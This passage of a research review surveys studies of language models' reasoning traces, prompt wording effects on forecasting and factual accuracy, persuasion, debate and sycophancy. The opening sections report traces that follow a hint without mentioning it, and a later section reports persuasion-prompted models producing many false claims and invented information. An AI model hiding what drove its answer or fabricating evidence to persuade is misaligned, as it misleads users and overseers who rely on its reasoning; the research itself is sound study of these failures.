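Someone who reads only the final answer may miss even more. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

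Researchers can run a similar test without an artificial hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that change models' decisions on job applicants, loans and university admissions but don't appear in the models' written reasoning.

### Incomplete traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a model. They tested three small models by replacing traces that had followed a hint without mentioning it with an ellipsis. In many of the settings, this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, so the text had mattered even though it left out the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a trace that never mentions it. For example, a hint that a professor opposes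 rent caps might lead a model to write at length about construction, which might then push its answer to "no".

Their evidence from repeated sampling is weaker. When they drew 16 traces per question from one model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. If every trace had the same chance of mentioning the professor, 13 per cent would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89), and someone who read only one trace would usually miss the mention. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50 per cent, and for two less obvious kinds of hint, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

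A trace can be useful even if it omits some of the reasoning behind an answer. In the forecasting study, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading answer for two-thirds of questions, even when it didn't change which answer was leading. A trace can also expose errors. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the change. The written steps can't fully explain how it got the right answer, but a reader can see that something went wrong. Traces can also help other models, as when GPT-5.1's reasoning helped a model trained by Yuan and colleagues revise its forecasts.

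### Grading a trace

A trace that reports the rent studies correctly and answers the main objection should score well as an argument, even if the model's conclusion was already fixed. A separate test is needed to show that the model reached that conclusion by weighing the studies. The test should use the same kind of question, model and prompt, because the results above vary so much with all three.

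For the rent question, a researcher could reverse the findings of the construction studies in the prompt and run both versions many times. If the verdict and the trace both change to match the reversed findings, the studies probably influenced the answer. If the trace includes the new findings but the verdict stays the same, its discussion of construction doesn't explain the verdict against the cap. Opposing the cap might still be reasonable on other grounds, such as property rights, but then a faithful trace should include those grounds.

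Graders should be especially careful with criteria that reward signs of deliberation, such as considering the other side or changing one's mind, since stock phrases can satisfy them. If researchers can edit the trace, they can delete an objection that was supposedly weighed, let the model continue from there, and see whether the verdict changes. Some companies hide their models' traces, so outsiders can't run this test on those models, but they can still change the evidence or add a hint and see whether the answers change.

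## Which prompting methods make answers more accurate?

Prompting guides recommend dozens of phrases that supposedly improve a model's answers. Researchers can test these phrases on factual questions and forecasts, whose answers can be checked. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on forecasts, described in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*.

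### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. Each model answered every question under 38 prompts. The control prompt was only a request for a probability between 0 and 100 per cent, and the other 37 added an instruction or changed the wording. The table shows how some of those 37 changed the Brier score, where a negative change means better forecasts.

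| Prompt | Key wording | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" | −0.011 |
| Chain-of-thought | "Approach this question step-by-step" | −0.011 |
| Step back | "identify the high-level principle or abstraction that could guide your reasoning" | −0.011 |
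| Simulated debate | "Simulate a 3 turn debate between two sides who disagree" | −0.003 |
| Superforecaster persona | "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | "Start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge." | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | "Generate 5 candidate answers to the question, providing reasoning for each." | +0.033 |

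The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and models, and corrected for testing 37 prompts at once. Only the last two prompts in the table had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts much worse. The four models averaged about 0.216 across all prompts, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, so a loss of 0.03 removes most of their advantage over that baseline.

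According to the paper, no other prompt had a significant effect even before the correction. This seems to be a mistake, because the p-values it presents as uncorrected match its test statistics only after a correction. Without one, the frequency prompt has a p-value of about 0.01, and the next three prompts in the table fall just below 0.05. The conclusion still stands, since about two of 37 useless prompts would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

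A simpler analysis, which compared each prompt's scores with the control's and treated every answer as independent, gave more favorable results. The frequency, base-rate and step-back prompts showed statistically significant gains of 0.015 to 0.019, even after correction. But four models' answers to the same question aren't independent, because the models tend to be wrong about the same events. All 37 comparisons also used the same control answers. If the control happened to do badly on these questions, most of the other prompts would look helpful, and 25 of the 37 did score better than the control.

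In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on six models, adding the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the promising instructions from the first study. Others came from published research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools. The best prompt, which combined the instructions drawn from research on human judgement, improved the Brier score by only 0.009, which was not significant. In the simpler analysis, six prompts beat the control before correction and none did afterwards. This counts against the gains in the first study. The second study reused the same 100 questions, so instructions that had looked good on them partly by luck should have looked good again.

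These results don't rule out that wording can help. Each estimate in the first study has a margin of error of about 0.011, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.01, which would justify adding a sentence to the prompt. The evidence for asking about base rates is weak but favourable, and the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

### Why a forecaster's method may not help a model

In the second study, only one prompt, written by superforecasters, significantly reduced accuracy. It raised the Brier score by 0.023. In the simpler analysis, the harm was significant only before correction. The prompt instructs the model to state the odds of the event, list two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each is true, and then give a final answer.

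One possible explanation is that the prompt includes no question about how likely the related statements are. Suppose that construction has a 40 per cent chance of falling after a rent cap, that this rises to 80 per cent if interest rates jump, and that a jump has a 10 per cent chance. The 40 per cent figure already accounts for a possible jump. A human forecaster would probably recognise this and stay near 40 per cent, while a model that averages 40 and 80 would give 60 per cent.

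The Bayesian prompt could go wrong in a similar way. It tells the model to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the event will happen})}{P(\text{evidence if it won't})}$$

Suppose the chance that construction falls is 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. Builders then announce that they are cancelling projects, which is twice as likely if construction is going to fall than if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. If the model recalls three news reports of the same announcement and updates for each, the odds reach 16 to 3, or 84 per cent. Bayes' rule is correct, but updating this way requires the reports to be independent evidence, and the prompt doesn't make the model check whether they are.

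Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. Forecasts were bolder under the Bayesian prompt, averaging 19.9 points away from 50 per cent, compared with 13.4 under the control. But boldness alone can't explain the prompts' effects on accuracy. The chain-of-thought and propose-evaluate-select prompts produced similarly bold forecasts, at 17.2 and 17.5 points away, yet the first seemed to improve accuracy slightly and the second clearly reduced it.

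A model without search also has to recall the base rate, whereas a human forecaster can look up, for example, how often cities that debated a rent cap went on to adopt one. The model may produce a plausible number that isn't based on any actual count.

Models seem to learn these habits better from training than from instructions. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) trained a model on forecasting questions, and the share of its answers that explicitly started from a base rate rose from 9 to 50 per cent. Its forecasts also became more accurate, but the training changed other habits too, so the use of base rates may not explain the improvement. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the Brier score and four other scoring rules as rewards in training, and most of the resulting models beat the untrained one. When Schoenegger and colleagues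 only told models that a Brier score would measure their accuracy, the forecasts did not improve.

### Newer models

The models in those prompt studies date from 2024. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the closest repetition on current models. Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results without web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that came out in 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models tested on them.

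On the 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations. This was lower than the 0.035 that would have come from always predicting the average effect of the other papers. Vivalt also tried two other prompts, one asking for a structured comparison with similar studies in the literature and the other asking for a mixture of scenarios, but neither changed the results much. Using base rates, the most promising idea from 2025, therefore brought no clear benefit here, although asking for relevant literature may add little when the model is already reading a detailed research plan.

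*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) measured the effect of wording more precisely, using football predictions. It compared asking models for the score of a match first with asking for the probabilities first. The Brier scores differed by 0.0008, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029. This interval rules out a gain as large as 0.01 from this one change of order.

### Chain-of-thought prompts on academic questions

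The most careful tests of common prompts on factual questions, rather than forecasts, come from the Wharton School. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each one 25 times under each prompt. The direct prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and the chain-of-thought prompt told it to "Think step by step."

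| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy with the chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3% |

The step-by-step instruction works by making a model write intermediate results, which it can then use in the next step. A reasoning model does this without being told, so the instruction is mostly redundant, yet it still made reasoning models take 20 to 80 per cent longer. Many ordinary models also explained their steps when Meincke and colleagues neither asked for step-by-step reasoning nor forbade it. Much of the gain in the table therefore comes from comparing the chain-of-thought prompt with one that forbids reasoning, which few users would write.

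Higher average accuracy can also come with less reliability. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 per cent under the chain-of-thought prompt. Suppose, for example, that a model always gets 50 easy questions right and 50 hard ones wrong. Reasoning step by step raises its success rate on the hard ones to 20 per cent, but makes it get the easy ones wrong 4 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy rises from 50 to 58 per cent. But the chance of getting an easy question right 25 times in a row is 0.96^25, or 36 per cent, so the number of questions it gets right all 25 times falls from 50 to about 18.

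### Expert personas

Another Wharton study tested prompts that tell a model it is an expert. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that six models answered nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 similarly hard ones in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy. Even on physics questions, a physics expert persona did little better than no persona. Telling a model to answer like a toddler had more effect, reducing accuracy in four of the six models. Models given the wrong kind of expertise sometimes refused to answer because the question was outside their field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

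In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) got somewhat better results with expert personas when they tested nine open-weight models on 27 sets of questions, including economics, law and history. The personas either helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of the sets, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37 per cent of the sets and got worse on none when told it was an expert in a fairly specific field. But Gemma 2 27B got worse on twice as many sets as it improved on when told it was an expert in a very narrow field.

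Luz de Araujo and colleagues also added irrelevant details to prompts, such as "Your favorite color is green." Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure uses the worst result from 12 names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical detail. Still, if mentioning a favourite colour can change accuracy, a small gain from "You are an economist" could come from adding extra words rather than from the economist role.

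All these academic questions have a single correct answer, which limits what they show about societal questions. A physics question requires the model to pick one option, but an answer about rent caps might make ten factual claims, and longer reasoning gives the model room to add false ones. Step-by-step reasoning helps most when the model knows the facts but has to combine them. Answering whether Massachusetts will vote on rent control requires a fact from June 2026, which rewording the question can't supply to a model trained on older text. Asking the model to answer as an economist might also affect which costs and benefits it mentions, and a multiple-choice test can't detect that.

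### Asking for more facts

Telling a model to use more facts and evidence can make its answers less accurate when it is also trying to persuade, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) show in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The models were told to move people towards a set position on one of 707 issues. Each used one of eight prompts, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting many facts. The basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

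The prompt asking for facts moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts based on moral values and on listening first moved it less than the basic one. But the stated facts were often wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table gives the share of claims it rated as accurate.

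| Model | Prompt asking for facts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When prompted for facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. At these rates, a typical conversation contained roughly nine or ten false claims instead of about two. A model that has to keep producing evidence for one side may run out of true points and start making false ones.

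Using a model trained to pick persuasive replies also reduced accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly increasing persuasion, so training on persuasive material does not always make a model less accurate.

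The amount of information seems to have persuaded people more than the false claims that came with it. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The results show that a prompt can make an answer include more factual claims while lowering its accuracy. But all these models were arguing for one side, so the results don't show that asking for evidence makes a balanced answer less accurate.

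### Search and supplied evidence

Changing what a model can read is a bigger change than rewording its prompt. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the fact-checking site PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Ordinary models had F1 scores, averaged over the six labels, of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Reasoning models did little better, and web search helped moderately.

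The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles that resembled each claim, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the article on the claim itself was usually among them, so a model could get the right answer by finding that article and copying its label. Copying is useful for checking an old claim, but the test doesn't show how well a model would judge a new one from the same kind of evidence. It would be easy to repeat the test without the verdicts and the matching articles.

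Search helped with the IPCC's climate labels but not with Hobor and colleagues' unpublished statistics, so its benefit seems to depend on whether the answer, or useful evidence about it, is online. More context doesn't always help forecasts either. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), giving models facts drawn from other forecasters' comments did not significantly improve accuracy. Vivalt found that studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. This suggests that detail helps, but the reason may instead be that researchers write longer plans for more predictable studies.

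### Pooling several answers

Averaging forecasts has a mathematical advantage that no wording can match. If *n* forecasts *p* have the average *p̄*, and *o* is the outcome, then

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast. The first term on the right is the average score of the individual forecasts, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose three models give a 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance that construction falls, and it does. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The pooled forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09. The third model did better than the pooled forecast, but nobody knew in advance that it would be the best of the three.

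The average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average, and it improves on them by exactly the amount they disagree. Pooling different models therefore usually helps more than asking one model repeatedly. In an early example from 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of 12 models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

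Asking a model the same question repeatedly and averaging its answers can still improve accuracy if the answers vary, as Yuan and colleagues found when they averaged ten of GPT-5.1's forecasts. Newer models may gain less. When Vivalt sent identical requests twice, GPT-5.1's two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.90, while those of the five newer or larger models correlated at 0.96 to 0.99.

A prompt can't get this benefit by asking for several answers in one reply, because the model writes its second answer with the first already in its context. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for three separate answers and then the most consistent one, and the forecasts got slightly worse, though not significantly.

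Voting on facts is riskier than averaging forecasts. If a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, taking the majority answer from 21 independent runs raises its accuracy to about 83 per cent, but if it is correct only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 17 per cent. Voting filters out random mistakes, but it makes an error more likely when most runs share it, such as the wrong answer that the Massachusetts initiative is still on the ballot.

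### Debate between models

In a debate, models read one another's reasoning and can change their answers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes an early experiment in which three copies of a model raised their accuracy in arithmetic from about 70 to 95 per cent after two rounds of debate. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that models answering questions about social norms in different cultures did better after a debate in 19 of 21 settings, by 7 per cent on average. Because that comparison was with single models, part of the gain may come from having a second opinion rather than from the debate itself.

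Schneider and Schramm gave 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to groups of three models and took each group's median forecast before and after the models read one another's forecasts and reasons. They measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
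| The same three models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The best-supported gain from debate is small. Debate lowered log loss by about 0.02, which is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6 to 61.8 per cent, and this gain wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons. Taking the median of the three models' forecasts had already improved log loss more. Single forecasts from the models had an average log loss of about 0.53 with full information and 0.54 with partial information, and taking the median lowered these by roughly 0.03 and 0.07.

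Debate between copies of one model does little to improve accuracy. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof by Choi, Zhu and Li that, under a simplified model of belief, further rounds of debate don't raise expected accuracy when every participant has the same input. Debate tends to make the copies agree more, on wrong answers as well as right ones. Arithmetic may be an exception, because one copy can point to the line where another went wrong, which isn't possible with a forecast that construction has a 70 per cent chance of falling.

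### Reasoning effort and the choice of model

Vivalt also compared the models' highest effort settings with a lower one with half the output limit. Only four of the 11 comparisons showed a significant difference. The lower setting increased the error by 6.5 to 9.1 per cent in three of them and reduced it by 2.4 per cent in the other. Repeating the same request at the same setting changed the error of Claude Fable 5 by 8 per cent. Higher effort probably helped Claude Opus 4.8, whose error rose by 6.5 and 9.1 per cent at the lower setting but changed by less than 2 per cent when Vivalt repeated the request. These results, and the dip in accuracy that Lacombe and colleagues saw at medium thinking budgets, give little support for a general rule that more thinking produces better answers.

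Choosing a better model can improve accuracy more than any of the prompts. On Vivalt's 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's error was 29 per cent lower than GPT-5.1's. But in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked models without search 3,000 prediction-market questions, and the newer and larger versions of Claude were not significantly more accurate than the others. A more capable model may have little advantage when a question depends on recent news that none of the models has access to.

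## How do prompting methods change the position a model takes?

Adding one sentence to "Should the city cap rents?" can change a model's answer from yes to no. No answer key can show whether the new answer is better, so researchers have to look at what caused the change.

### Two rent-cap prompts

Suppose a model answers yes in 40 of 100 runs when the prompt is only "Should the city cap rents? Reply yes or no." A researcher then adds one of these sentences before the question:

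- "The cap exempts every building finished after 2026."
- "I own three apartment buildings in the city."

Suppose the exemption raises the number of yeses to 60, and mentioning the user's property lowers it to 20. Both changes are 20 points, but only the first is justified. Exempting new buildings weakens the argument that a cap deters construction, so a model that gives weight to that argument should answer yes more often. What the user owns has no bearing on what the city should do. The researcher can check whether the model responds only to relevant facts by changing the ones added to the prompt. If the cap covers new buildings too, the model should answer yes less often, but its answers should stay the same whether the user is a landlord or a tenant.

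Users' opinions can also contain evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis, which a patient has good reason to believe. A landlord who writes "I cancelled two projects when the council announced the cap" has given the model a relevant fact, though the landlord has a stake in the issue. Researchers often measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting how often a model switches its answer after the user states a view. *BASIL* (2025) points out that this count includes reasonable switches.

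A model that rarely follows a user's suggestions may simply be stubborn. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent, which makes Opus look better. But when the same suggestion came from a more credible source, Sonnet followed it 98 per cent of the time and Opus only 27 per cent, even though some of those suggestions were correct.

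### Asking for reasons and second thoughts

*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasoning prompts affect the opinions of ten ordinary models. Its Preference, Opinion and Belief survey (POBs) has 12 to 38 multiple-choice questions on each of 20 topics. Fourteen topics contrast two positions, such as socialism and capitalism, and the other six cover subjects such as sports and careers. Each model answered every question five times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt asked for only a letter, the reasoning prompt asked for reasons first, and the self-reflection prompt showed the model its previous answer and asked it to reconsider.

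Each answer has a polarity *p* from −1 to 1. On whether governments should regulate AI more, for example, "strongly agree" is −1, "neutral" is 0 and "strongly disagree" is 1. *Reliability* measures how closely the *k* valid answers to one question agree:

$$r_q = 1-\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|p_i-p_j|}{2}$$

If a model answers "agree" (0.5) four times and "disagree" (−0.5) once, four of the ten pairs of answers differ by 1, so its reliability on that question is 0.8. The other two measures are the non-neutrality index (NNI) and the topical consistency index (TCI):

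$$\text{NNI} = \text{mean of } |p| \qquad\qquad \text{TCI} = 1-\text{SD}(\bar p_q)$$

The NNI is the average strength of a model's answers on a topic, whichever side they take, with refusals counted as 0. For the TCI, researchers average the repeated answers to each question and take the standard deviation of these averages across the topic. A model that always takes the same side with the same strength gets a TCI of 1.

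Each cell below gives the scores under the direct, reasoning and self-reflection prompts, in that order.

| Model | Reliability | Non-neutrality | Topical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99, 0.96, 0.93 | 0.79, 0.69, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.62, 0.59 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.45, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.49, 0.50 |
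| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95, 0.92, 0.89 | 0.36, 0.54, 0.51 | 0.58, 0.57, 0.61 |
| Average of all ten | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.53, 0.56, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.56 |

The reasoning prompt slightly lowered reliability in nine of the ten models. Llama's reliability fell from 0.99 to 0.93, which means the average gap between two of its answers to the same question grew from 0.02 to 0.14, on a scale where "agree" and "strongly agree" are 0.5 apart. The reasoning prompt also made four models more neutral and six less neutral. Compared with reasoning alone, self-reflection raised topical consistency in all ten models, by 0.03 on average.

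The jump in GPT-4o's non-neutrality may come partly from a drop in refusals. The GPT models refused most often under the direct prompt and much less under the other two. Since the index counts a refusal as neutral, a model that stops refusing scores as less neutral even if its leaning hasn't changed.

The worked examples in the prompts could also have influenced the answers. Kour and colleagues say they chose examples from unrelated domains, but one is about whether to raise taxes on high earners, which is a political cue in a survey that asks about socialism and capitalism. The example's answer is "Yes, slightly", and in the self-reflection prompt it then changes to a significant increase.

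Some of the changes after self-reflection were sensible. When asked how far climate change would affect its life, Llama 3.3 70B first chose "significantly", then switched to "not at all" because, as a digital assistant, it has no life to affect. Other changes were harder to defend. DeepSeek 2.5 first disagreed that businesses should mainly maximise profits for shareholders, then strongly agreed without having received any new information, citing companies' duty to their owners. The share of answers that changed by at least one point, such as from "neutral" to "strongly agree", ranged from almost none for GPT-4o to 8 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

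### Is neutrality a sign of quality?

A model that answered "neutral" to every question in POBs would get perfect scores on all three measures without reading the questions. Kour and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.9 between non-neutrality and topical consistency, and interpret it as a tension between holding strong opinions and being consistent. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because answers that are all close to neutral must also be close to one another.

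The consistency index also penalises some reasonable positions, such as supporting a limit on yearly rent increases but opposing a freeze. The researchers acknowledge that inconsistency can reflect a nuanced view.

They also say that neutrality isn't always desirable. A bank would have good reason to want a customer-service chatbot that stays out of politics. But one POBs topic is "LGBTQ+ Inclusion vs. Restriction", and whether a model should be neutral about equal rights is a disputed value judgement. A benchmark that rewards neutrality on every topic assumes that it should be.

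A neutral answer is also weak evidence of how the model reasoned. A model might choose "neutral" on the rent cap because it finds the arguments evenly balanced, or because it always chooses the middle option. The exemption for new buildings could help distinguish these cases, since a model that had weighed the arguments should move at least slightly towards the cap.

Models' descriptions of their own positions are also unreliable. When Kour and colleagues asked directly which side of each topic the models favoured, the models gave noticeably more neutral answers than they had given to the detailed questions. They particularly understated how progressive their answers to the detailed questions had been.

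### Thinking modes in newer models

Many newer models have a thinking mode that developers can turn on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison than adding an instruction to the prompt. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times in each mode. Turning on thinking changed the majority verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. The moral theory that a model named as the basis for its verdict, such as utilitarianism, changed more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

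The comparison between models is unreliable because they reasoned for very different lengths. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude's verdicts may have stayed the same because it did hardly any extra reasoning.

Madur reports that thinking brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. On average, the number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 (p = 0.026, uncorrected for the study's many other comparisons). But Madur selected these scenarios for that disagreement, some of which was probably due to chance, so a second round of instant answers might also have shown more agreement. Of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, four lost their unanimity with thinking on. Repeating the instant mode would show how much of either change is due to chance.

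The study tested rewording on only ten pairs of scenarios with the same meaning, which is too few to show much about its effect. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs in both modes, but even ten out of ten is compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a model that changes its verdict on up to 26 per cent of rewordings. Madur also reports that thinking made DeepSeek's verdicts a third as likely to vary with people's race, age or other characteristics, but the number of cases only fell from three in ten to one in ten.

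Other tests suggest that reasoning can remove some biases and leave others. Huang found that maximum reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards options based on their position, reducing the measured effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards particular answer words remained. Huang also found that even when set to reason at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5 per cent of calls, so a comparison of "no reasoning" with "low effort" might be comparing two identical conditions.

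In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Qwen models' positions on the Political Compass generally varied less across versions of the prompt when thinking was on. The lower reliability in POBs may not conflict with this, because POBs used ordinary models and measured variation across repeats of the same prompt. But longer reasoning doesn't always make answers more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B changed 26.9 per cent of its moral verdicts after superficial edits, compared with 12.9 to 21.2 per cent for other models.

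### Counterarguments, wording and language

A counterargument might give a model a good reason to change its position. Alali and colleagues tested this on nine models and 24 issues, most of them international disputes. They asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they changed the prompt in four ways and counted how often the stance changed.

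| Change to the prompt | Stance changes | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Add a brief argument for the other side | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Add brief arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| Reverse the question | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| Translate it into a local language | 30 of 126 | 24% |

Translating the question changed the stance most often, but questions about disputes between countries with different languages were asked in both languages, and a change in either one counted, so the stance had two chances to change. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. The dispute was the same in both cases, so at least one of those answers depended on the language.

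The counterarguments were too short to show much about whether the models respond to reasons. A typical one was "Ukraine says the 2022 invasion violated sovereignty", which would not be new information for any of these models. GPT-5 first called democratic aspirations the "primary driver" of the Arab Spring. After a short counterargument, it wrote that democracy was "not the main motivation". Both answers mentioned corruption and unemployment, so GPT-5's verdict seems to have changed without any new information.

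Some of the changes may also be noise, or may occur because the prompts ask different questions. The models ran at a high temperature (0.9), and the study doesn't report how often repeating the direct questions changes the majority answer. One of the listed issues is "Who owns Crimea?", but the sample prompt that gives both sides' arguments asks who *should* own it. Someone could answer Russia to one question and Ukraine to the other without contradicting themselves, because "owns" can mean either control or legal title.

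Keeping the same position across prompts isn't necessarily better than changing it. DeepSeek supported China's position on Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands under every prompt. That could equally reflect a considered view or training that makes the model repeat the Chinese government's position whatever evidence it receives.

Wording alone can also change a model's position. *Framing the Narrative* compared the politically loaded terms that each side uses and, separately, built one side's premise into the question. For rent caps, the first change would be like replacing "tenant protections" with "price controls", and the second would be like asking "Since rent caps destroy housing, should the city adopt one?" Loaded terms moved the open-weight models' stance by an average of 0.88 points, and premises moved it by 1.22. A model with no reason to doubt a premise might reasonably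 treat it as information, but a change of label adds no information about the policy.

### The user's opinion and reasoning effort

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, compared hints about what the user thinks with explicit instructions. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity, and ran each ten times on six models. Half of the prompts contained a stated belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and a yes-or-no question about it. The other half added an instruction to focus on evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view.

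Every belief appeared alongside its opposite, so a model with a fixed opinion would agree with the user half of the time and disagree the other half. The table shows the percentage of agreement minus the percentage of disagreement. A score of 0 means the user had no overall influence, and 100 means the model always agreed with the user.

| Model | User states a belief | User also asks for evidence on one side |
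|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 19 |
| Apertus 70B | 2 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −6 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 70 |

A stated belief had a small effect, statistically significant only for Qwen and GPT-5 Nano. Gemini's 8-point effect might also have been significant if the test had not grouped its hedged answers with its disagreements.

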